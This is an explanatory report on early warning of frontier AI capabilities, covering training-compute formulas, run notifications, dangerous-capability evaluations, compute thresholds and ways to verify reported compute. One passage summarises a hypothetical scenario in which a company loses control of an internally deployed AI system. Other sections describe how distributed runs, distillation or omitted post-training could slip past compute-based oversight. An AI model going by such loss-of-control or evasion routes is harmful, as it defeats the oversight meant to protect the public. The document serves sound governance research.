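# Early warning of AI capabilities before release: compute reports, registration of training runs and dangerous-capability evaluations

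## What can be known about a model before its release

Early warning of AI capabilities means finding out what a new AI model may be able to do before a company releases it. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best existing models. They can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions or operate a computer. Building one takes months, during which the company accumulates information about the model. Some of that information can reach a government or an independent tester while there is still time to act. The four most important kinds are the amount of computation used in training, the notice a developer files about a training run, the documentation of the training data, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

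Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). People also use "compute" loosely for the chips and data centres that do the arithmetic. A dataset is the text, images, code or other material from which the model learns. A capability is something the model can do, whether or not its developer intended it. An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the model tasks and records what it does.

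A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine areas to test, including breaking into computer systems, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems. Early warning is mostly about what a model can do. The paper treats what a model is inclined to do as a separate question that requires different tests.

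### From plan to public release

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mesh of simple calculating units. It stores what it learns in the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a design phase in which engineers decide how many layers the network will have, which dataset it will learn from and how many times training will pass over each item. These choices largely determine how much compute training will use, so the developer has a fair estimate before training starts. Meanwhile, staff collect the data and clean it, removing duplicates, harmful material and sometimes dangerous knowledge.

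Developers then begin pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from the whole dataset. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs post-training to become useful. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want.

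Bengio and colleagues write that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models larger. This complicates early warning, because a growing share of a model's capabilities develops after pre-training, the stage that is easiest to see from outside.

Once the model works, the developer connects it to other software, such as web access, filters for harmful content and programs that let it carry out long tasks. The company's own staff are often the first users, and the public usually hears nothing of this internal deployment. A limited release to selected customers or testers may follow. Shevlane and colleagues recommend exposing the model to more of the world gradually, as evidence of its safety builds up. Public release comes last. The developer can keep the weights and let people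 use the model over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The stages overlap in practice, and developers go on changing models after release.

Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders most easily forget. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company, afraid of its competitors, uses a new system for its own AI research. The system speeds up that research until the company loses control of it, all before any release. Some employees are worried but do not know whom in government to contact. The scenario is a planning exercise and gives no evidence that such an event is likely, but it shows that a warning timed for the day of public release can come too late.

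### Who holds the information, and when

The table sets out the four kinds of information in the order in which they can first exist.

| Information | First exists | Becomes firm | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | In planning, as an estimate | When post-training ends | The developer; a company that rents out the chips knows part of it | Roughly how capable the model will be overall |
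| Dataset documentation | During data collection | When the developer has chosen the last post-training data | The developer | The fields in which the model is likely to be strong |
| Notification of the run | When the developer files it, which it can do once it has dates and a compute estimate | When the developer updates it at the end of training | The developer, then the authority | Who is training a model, where, when and on what scale |
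| Evaluation results | During pre-training, on unfinished copies of the model | After post-training, on the version meant for release | The developer, and any outside tester to whom it gives access | What the model did in a particular test |

Compute, the first of the four items in the table, is also the hardest to hide. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute both detectable and easy to measure. Data is neither. A dataset is a set of files that is easy to copy, and outsiders depend almost entirely on the developer's description of it.

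A description of the training data can indicate what a model might be able to do. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the example of biological sequence data, the written-out code of genes and proteins. If a developer includes such data in pre-training, an assessor has reason to ask whether the model will have biological skills that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

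A notification is a developer's report to an authority about one training run or model. It creates no new knowledge. It moves knowledge out of the company, and its worth depends on what the developer puts in. Belfield would have developers report, before training starts:

- the dates on which training should begin and end, and the compute they expect to use;
- a description of the pre-training data;
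- the capability they expect, and whether it will come near any risk threshold;
- how they will watch for surprises during the run;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how they protect it;
- which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

The items can also be checked against one another, because duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. Suppose a developer reports 100,000 chips running for 100 days but describes a dataset that would suit a run a tenth as long. The model may be unusually large, training may repeat the same data many times, or one of the figures may be wrong. The mismatch alone does not show which, but the authority can ask the developer about it months before there is a finished model to test.

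Evaluations come last because they need a model to test, but they can start before a large training run begins. A developer can test its previous models and the small experimental ones it builds before the run. Shevlane and colleagues propose using those results to forecast what the planned model will be like, then testing that model at regular intervals during training. A bad result could lead the developer to delay or pause the run, change the data or the method, or train a smaller model.

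The table has no row for algorithms, which Sastry and colleagues name as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with compute and data. Better algorithms draw more capability from the same compute and data. A company that has found a better training method could therefore report its chips and dataset accurately and still produce a model more capable than anyone expected from those reports. The improvement would show up only in the test results.

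### More capable, or capable of something new

Whether the next model will be more capable than the last is a separate question from which new capability it will have, and the first can be answered reasonably well early on. General performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute, and researchers describe this relationship with formulas called scaling laws. An authority that learns of a training run ten times larger than any previous one can therefore expect a better model.

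Predicting a model's specific capabilities is much harder than predicting its general ability. Shevlane and colleagues note that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, so tests on smaller models give no sign of them, and that others get worse before they get better as models grow. The amount of training compute allows a guess at general ability but doesn't show whether a model has a particular skill. Dataset documentation can narrow the guess, and evaluations can settle some of it.

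Even an evaluation covers only the abilities its designers thought to test. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems markedly better when prompted to reason step by step. The model had this ability at release, but nobody had looked for it. Within a few years, this unforeseen technique became one of the main sources of progress. Developers now train "reasoning systems" to write out intermediate steps, and Bengio and colleagues credit the approach with large gains in mathematics and science.

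The answers to the two questions also allow different preparations. Knowing that a more capable model is coming is enough to justify booking testers and computing time. A government needs to know which capability is coming before it can warn hospitals about a particular kind of cyberattack, or companies that make DNA to order about a particular kind of customer.

### Lead time, and what it is for

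A warning is early if it reaches somebody who can act on it before the capability is in use or widely available. The lead time is the time between the warning's arrival and that use or availability. A model has no single lead time, because a capability comes into use in steps.

In an invented schedule for the same 100-day run, post-training lasts another 60 days, staff begin using the model on day 160, selected customers get it on day 190, and the public gets it on day 220. A notification that arrives 30 days before training starts gives an authority 190 days until internal use and 250 until public release. A worrying test result from a half-trained copy on day 50 leaves 110 days until internal use and 170 until public release. Thorough tests of the finished model might end on day 175, which is 15 days after staff start using it and 45 days before the public does. The notification gives the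 most time to respond but the least information about any particular danger, while the final tests give the most information and the least time.

Not long ago, Belfield writes, governments first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. With advance notice, testers can keep people free to examine the model when training finishes. Security agencies can help protect the data centre from spies and saboteurs during the run, and police, schools and job-retraining services can prepare for the model's effects. Wasil and colleagues compare this preparation to planning for terrorism or pandemics, where officials do not know the exact form or date of the threat.

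Early information also matters because release can be irreversible. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can restrict its service or shut it down, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, since they are as easy to copy as any other file. Theft has the same effect, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a government may have few ways to respond if somebody leaks or steals the weights of a powerful system.

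Companies object that a start date and a compute figure allow competitors to guess at a release date and at costs. Shevlane and colleagues add that early test results could tip off rivals, who might then rush out their own models with less testing. Belfield takes the concern seriously but sees substantial benefits to society in publishing dates and compute, and would weigh harm against benefit for each item. Details whose publication would do disproportionate harm would go only to trusted parties such as home governments. Companies also object that reporting is a burden, and the reply is that they already hold all this information. That seems right for dates, chips and data, but it is less convincing for the expected capability level, which is a forecast that a company may not have made carefully. Such forecasts are weakest on the second of the two questions above.

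Governments that act on a weak warning may also lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Several developers faced it in 2025, when they announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a danger threshold. They strengthened their safeguards without waiting for certainty.

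### Where the idea came from

The proposal that governments should systematically monitor AI development goes back to Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They were concerned with biased facial recognition and faked videos as much as with catastrophe, and early warning was the last of six uses they gave for the measurements. But they set out the core of the later debate, arguing that inputs such as compute and datasets can give earlier signs of progress than performance scores do, and that a government that monitors where large amounts of compute are in use may learn who is about to build highly capable systems. They expected officials to work mostly from published research and products on sale, and outside some security matters they did not ask for privileged access to company information.

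Two years later, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that companies apply the idea internally, with tests before, during and after training. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to follow a version of this plan (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They committed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also committed to share details they cannot publish with trusted parties, including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company.

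The promise was voluntary, though the European Union has since made some documentation of this kind a legal duty. Developers' own safety policies have set part of the timetable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of the common elements it lists is a schedule for evaluations, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment.

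## Counting the compute of a training run and checking the count

A developer can calculate training compute from the chips used or from the model trained. Either method is a short multiplication, but deciding what to include is harder. An outsider checking the figure has to rely on visible evidence of the run, such as chip purchases and electricity use.

### Two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods. One uses the hardware:

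compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the most that a chip can do in theory. Utilization is the share of that peak which the chips reach on average, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Take an invented run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.46 × 10^26 FLOP

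The other method uses the model's architecture:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the way a network learns. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error (the backward pass). If the invented run trains 1 trillion active parameters on 57.6 trillion tokens, the total is

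6 × 10^12 × 57.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.46 × 10^26 FLOP

The results match because the numbers in the example are consistent with each other. In a real run the results will differ somewhat, and a large gap means one of the inputs is wrong.

The example run adds about 3.46 × 10^24 FLOP a day. After 42 minutes it passes 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. It passes 10^25, the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny, on day 3, and 10^26, the threshold in California law, on day 29.

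The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters used for a given token. If the example model had 10 trillion parameters, of which 1 trillion were active, using the total would make the compute count ten times too high. Tokens count every time the model processes them during training. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

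The shortcut also leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of text a model processes at once. These are negligible for a large model trained on short passages, but a developer that trains on very long documents needs to count them.

In the hardware formula, utilization is the number most likely to be wrong. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer that was further training existing models measured utilization at each stage on a smaller model and applied the results to a larger one. Utilization was 85% in one stage and 56% in another, and the total came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. In post-training, utilization can be well below 30%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP from 4,000 chip-hours of post-training, only about 8% of what the chips could have done at peak.

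Developers far below a threshold can get around this by assuming 100% utilization. *Thomson*'s developer also did this and got 7.1 × 10^23, still far under 10^25, so the exact utilization didn't matter for that legal question. For the example run, the same assumption gives a ceiling of 8.64 × 10^26.

### What belongs in the total

Two honest developers can get different totals for the same run if they include different work. The Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when they compare it with the 10^25 threshold, but only compute that directly updates the parameters for the lower threshold of 10^23. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, offers principles without legal force. California's SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),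 counts compute from the original run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | No specific rule, but the general rule points to counting them | No rule | Counts reinforcement learning, without defining which operations |
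| Synthetic data | Counts the generation of private data, including discarded samples; leaves out public data | No rule | No rule |
| Abandoned runs | Leaves out exploratory research and failed data experiments | Leaves out discarded versions and branches | No rule |
| Fine-tuning of an existing model | Adds it to the original total; separate test for another company | No general rule; counts all the parts when developers combine models and train them together | Adds it to the original run |
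| Distillation | Leaves out the training of the larger model | No rule | No rule |
| Number format | All operations equal | All operations equal | Integer and floating-point operations, with no weighting |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly one year after the Commission's text. The date may be a mistake, or the guidelines may have been revised, so a developer preparing a count should check which version applies.

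Rollouts are the attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning, which training software then scores. They use compute when the model writes an attempt and again if it learns from it. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning takes 6. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts the tokens of the question as well as the answer, since the model processes both. It also notes that two runs with the same number of reinforcement-learning updates can use different amounts of compute, so a developer cannot measure compute by counting updates alone.

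The missing rule on rollouts could make a large difference to the count. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10, and says the compute for all 100 should count. If the model being trained generates the samples and each is one token long, generation takes 200 operations per parameter and training on the 10 kept samples takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would miss 77% of the total. Rollouts are effectively private synthetic data, so the same treatment seems right for them, though the Commission doesn't say so. The Commission does exclude the compute for training separate reward models that score answers.

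Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. If the example model is the teacher and generates 2 trillion of those tokens, that takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the data are private, the Commission's rule on synthetic data adds this compute to the student's total, which rises to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the line. The 3.46 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher don't count towards the student's total.

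This exclusion is convenient because a company may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model, but it also means that a very capable student model can have a low total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing models this way can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and they want regulators to allow for this. Their estimate is rough because it relies on experiments that weren't designed to measure the reduction.

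When the original developer continues training a model, including by fine-tuning, the Commission regards the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, a third is 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, or 33 days on the whole original cluster. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the EU classes the model as posing systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. The threshold is then 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one day on the same cluster, so a company modifying this model has good reason to ask for the actual figure.

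Leaving out abandoned runs is easier to justify, because they contribute only lessons for the engineers to the finished model. But they can still use a lot of compute. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites research in which smaller development runs made up at least half of the total environmental footprint. A reported total that omits such runs may therefore be much lower than the electricity bill would suggest.

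Using the wrong number format is a more ordinary mistake. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits, or in 8 bits with less precision, and they typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. A developer that trains in 8 bits but calculates compute from the chip's 16-bit peak, with the right utilization, will report half the true figure. The architecture formula avoids this error because it doesn't use the chip's peak speed. It also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, engineers often have chips repeat part of the forward pass, and both the Commission and the Forum exclude these repeats from the count. If engineers repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do about 8 operations per parameter per token where the formula counts 6, so a count taken from chip activity must be reduced by a quarter.

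### If post-training is left out

Suppose the 3.46 × 10^26 FLOP cover only pre-training and 60 days of post-training follow. If post-training uses half the chips at 20% utilization, it adds 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 3.97 × 10^26. A reported figure that leaves out post-training is then 13% too low. If post-training uses every chip at 40% utilization, it adds 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP, the total is 5.53 × 10^26, and the reported figure is 37% too low.

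The European Commission lets developers choose their method as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report, and it expects them to write down their assumptions. The true total is 15% above the reported figure in the lighter case, which is within the margin, and 60% above it in the heavier case, which is not. The margin is for honest uncertainty and does not excuse leaving out a stage on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

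The example run is far above both legal thresholds, so neither omission changes its legal position. Such omissions matter for a run close to a threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and another 60% of that in post-training, the total is 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. California's law covers this model only because legislators included reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in the compute count.

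Post-training's share of compute varies widely. It is about 0.6% in *EngGPT2*, while in *Thomson* continued pre-training and the second stage of reinforcement learning together account for 85%. Neither is a frontier model, so these figures don't establish what is typical at the frontier, but they show that an authority would be unwise to apply a standard percentage for post-training.

All these rules also leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for answers can usually substitute for about 100 times as much training compute.

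### Checking a report from outside

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find unreported runs. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

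**Chip purchases** set an upper limit on training compute. Unless it rents extra chips, a company with 100,000 of the example chips can't have used more than 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The limit is loose, because over a year the same chips could complete three and a half 100-day runs at 40% utilization or spend all their time serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved, or servers around the world could check each chip's location by timing its responses. Inspections need no new technology, but location checks need tamper-resistant chips, since anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make it seem to be somewhere else.

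**Cloud providers' customer records** cover chips that a developer rents. A provider knows how many chips each customer had, for how long, and the chips' peak speed, which are three of the four inputs to the hardware formula. It may not know the fourth input, utilization, or what the customer was doing. The records also miss developers that own their data centres, and one provider's records show only part of the compute when a customer splits its work among several. If the example developer rented 25,000 chips from each of four providers, each provider would see about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the California threshold. Somebody would have to combine the records and recognise subsidiaries that rent under other names.

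**Power draw** gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has had about 200,000 chips on roughly 300 MW. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so the 100,000 chips in the example run should need about 150 MW. Suppose the site steadily draws 150 MW over the 100 days, but the developer reports only 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would imply a utilization of about 10%, which is low for pre-training. The chips may also have been serving customers or running experiments that the rules leave out, or the report may be wrong.

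The check depends on the type of chip. *Thomson*'s developer uses a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Nvidia's B200. If each B200 used 2 kW, including its share of all other equipment, 150 MW would power 75,000 of them, with nearly 70% more peak capacity than the example cluster. It is also hard to tell from power use what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish training from other work by measures like this if a government were trying to hide the training.

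Satellite images can reveal a data centre under construction, well before a training run starts. Analysts can estimate how much power the site will be able to use from its cooling equipment and electrical substations. The images do not show which chips are inside, and a finished building looks much the same whatever the chips are computing.

The power and satellite checks work best on one huge site, but developers can divide a run between data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might work together on a large run. Twenty such clusters could hold the example run, and each would draw about 7.5 MW, a normal load for a data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect open development to stay in a few big sites, where training is more efficient, and a secret run to be spread out, so they put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for hidden buildings.

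Post-training is even harder to detect. Much of reinforcement learning is generating text, which needs less communication between chips than pre-training does and looks from outside like ordinary use of a model. Scher and Thiergart's most promising way to tell the two apart is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a small group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but cannot take part in a large training run. Such a group could presumably still generate text for reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training and acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international verification, one of which sets a separate numerical limit for post-training of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole.

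Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records everything its chips do to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The example cluster provides 240 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 7 million of them, so the records would have to account for more than 97% of the hours. Whistleblowers and staff interviews require far less infrastructure, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for many kinds of claim, including claims about development practices that meters don't record.

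### Verifying snapshots of the training

None of these checks looks at the training itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one that would (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in control software copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip records a hash, a short code that only that exact copy would produce.
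2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching transcript. The two sides then test whether that training would really have produced those weights, by a method meant to keep the data and the model secret from the inspector.

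The weights are copied at random times, so a developer can't swap in harmless ones just before a copy. Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, because the weights on that chip result from the run's whole training history.

The number of inspections follows from a probability. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Suppose a company owns a million chips and secretly puts 100,000 of them on the example run. In the last 30 days, when the run is already past 10^26, a randomly chosen chip has a 10% × 95% = 9.5% chance of holding incriminating evidence. To find at least one such chip with 90% probability, inspectors must examine

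ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.095) ≈ 23.1

chips, or 24 in practice. Larger runs are easier to catch, since they occupy more chips. By Shavit's own figures, a company with 100,000 chips would face about 770 inspections a year if the limit were 10^25 FLOP and about 60 if it were 1.3 × 10^26. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because snapshots from before the limit prove nothing.

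Shavit estimated in 2023 that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year worldwide, assuming 10 million chips. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit notes that the work grows as chips become faster and more numerous.

If it worked, this method could establish how much compute a training run used and even what share of the training used reinforcement learning, which power meters and purchase records cannot do. But Shavit acknowledges that the design has unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and would need exemptions that a cheat could exploit. Repeating a full training run would take as much compute as the original, and the result would probably not match exactly,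 so step 4 needs a reliable partial test. A year later, Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods of this kind still needed years of research.

### Estimates without the developer's help

Researchers also estimate compute from public information, using the same two formulas and guessing any missing values. This is straightforward for many open-weight models. For example, *ÜberWeb* gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, calculated as 6 × 8 billion parameters × 36 trillion training tokens.

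Estimates become much less accurate when fewer figures are published. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates the carbon emissions of training thousands of models. The expected error was 5–15% where the researchers had good compute figures, 40–70% where they had to guess the hardware and energy supply, and 90–150% where they had to guess the compute as well. These margins are for emissions, which also depend on the local electricity supply, so they can't be used as margins for compute.

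Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a widely used database of AI models, grades its compute estimates as "confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). For the example run, a confident estimate centred on the true value would range from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27, entirely above the California line. A likely estimate would start at 3.5 × 10^25, below that line, so it could not establish whether the run had crossed it. Even a speculative estimate, starting at 1.2 × 10^25, would place the run above the EU line. An authority can therefore use a very rough estimate to detect a missing report, but not to check whether a developer's figure is right within 30%.

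There may be no dependable public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026. When a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, outsiders have to estimate compute from chips, power and training time, and guess how much of the cluster was used for that model and how much post-training it received.

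## Choosing which training runs have to be reported

Epoch AI's database alone lists more than 3,700 AI models, far more than any authority could examine. Officials need a rule that identifies the few training runs that should be reported, and developers must be able to tell in advance whether it applies to them. The usual rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or closer scrutiny begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls training compute by far the most common metric for thresholds in AI policy, but advises against using it alone.

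### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is suitable for deciding which runs must be reported because an authority can use it early. The developer has an estimate before training starts. Training compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can help check it without seeing the model or the data.

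Compute also correlates with danger, but indirectly. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these relationships is imperfect. A capability can improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

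They would therefore use the threshold only as an initial filter. A developer whose training run crosses it would have to report the run and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The principle is that the more burdensome a duty is, the more accurate the measure that triggers it should be.

A compute threshold also separates developers by budget. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. At those rates, the example run would cost about $240 million. A threshold of 10^26 exempts universities and most start-ups and applies to companies that can afford to test their models. This protection weakens over time, since the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years.

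### Where the lines came from, and how many models they cover

The two best-known thresholds differ because policymakers wanted to cover different models. Heim and Koessler estimate that frontier models in 2024 used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26, above every model known at the time, to capture the next generation. EU legislators chose 10^25 because they wanted to include models as capable as the most advanced ones already available. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but California later adopted its 10^26 threshold.

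The number of models above each compute threshold has grown quickly. In the table, the July 2024 counts come from Heim and Koessler, and the mid-2025 counts come from Epoch AI's list of named models. The forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), with its conservative and aggressive scenarios in brackets.

| Threshold | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | Forecast for start of 2027 | Forecast for 2030 |
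|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 named, perhaps a handful more | 33, with 22 more possible | – | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | None reported | 2 with a numerical estimate | About 30 (10 to 80) | 235 (61 to 528) |

These counts are rough. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models. The two above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Some of the 33 were already on sale in July 2024, so part of the apparent growth comes from a more thorough search.

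An authority could also receive more notices than the forecasts suggest. Epoch AI counts only "notable" models that developers have announced, and it counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The data also leave out models that companies use only internally.

Executive Order 14110 set a second threshold, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. (The European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is unrelated.) Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good filter in biology. Little research exists on how the abilities of biological models grow with compute, and data quality matters more for them than for general models. Specialised biological tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models,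 so many more groups can build them. At the 2024 prices above, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

Biological models typically use a hundredth of the compute of general ones, but the order set their reporting threshold 1,000 times lower, which made it stricter on biology. The EU has no separate threshold for biology, so its general one can be too high to catch biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biological model trained on 10^24 FLOP, ten times the old US biology threshold and a tenth of the EU's general one. The European Commission can still decide that such a model poses systemic risk, and the paper argues that ESM3's specialised inputs and outputs are grounds for doing so. But officials would first have to find out about the model without a compute report, because its training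 compute is below the EU threshold.

### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Critics say that the link between compute and capability is too weak to base regulation on. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language-model company Cohere, points out that cleaner data, better training methods and new architectures can all improve a model without extra compute. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

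Some of the primer's evidence is weaker than it looks. It lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. But the numbers in those names are billions of parameters, and compute also depends on the number of training tokens. By the architecture formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses the same compute as one with 80 billion trained on 1.5 trillion. Cohere also cites tasks on which models got worse as training compute increased, but Heim and Koessler note that performance on some of these tasks improved again with even larger models.

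The argument from efficiency is harder to answer. As methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, so models trained with the amount of compute set by a fixed threshold gradually become more capable. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Until a capability first reached at 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 | Until the example model's capability needs less than 10^26 |
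|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 30 months | 16 months |
| 3× | 25 months | 14 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 5 months |

The lowest rate comes from research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. That research is several years old. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a newer method and got estimates that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. The other three rates are assumptions, and the answer ranges from about two years to under one depending on which is used. It is hard to settle on one rate because efficiency has to be measured against a test of performance, and Heim and Koessler report no agreement on which test to use or whether to apply it before or after post-training.

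Suppose the example run produces the first model with some dangerous capability. The developer has reported the run because it is above 10^26, and testers find the capability. At a gain of 3× a year, another developer could reproduce the capability about 14 months later with a run below California's threshold. A government would have those 14 months to prepare for developers it isn't watching, or five months at a gain of 16× a year.

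So better algorithms make a threshold less useful, especially for tracking who can repeat a known result. The loss is smaller for spotting the first model with a new capability, provided that new capabilities still appear first in the largest runs.

### When the most capable model is not the largest

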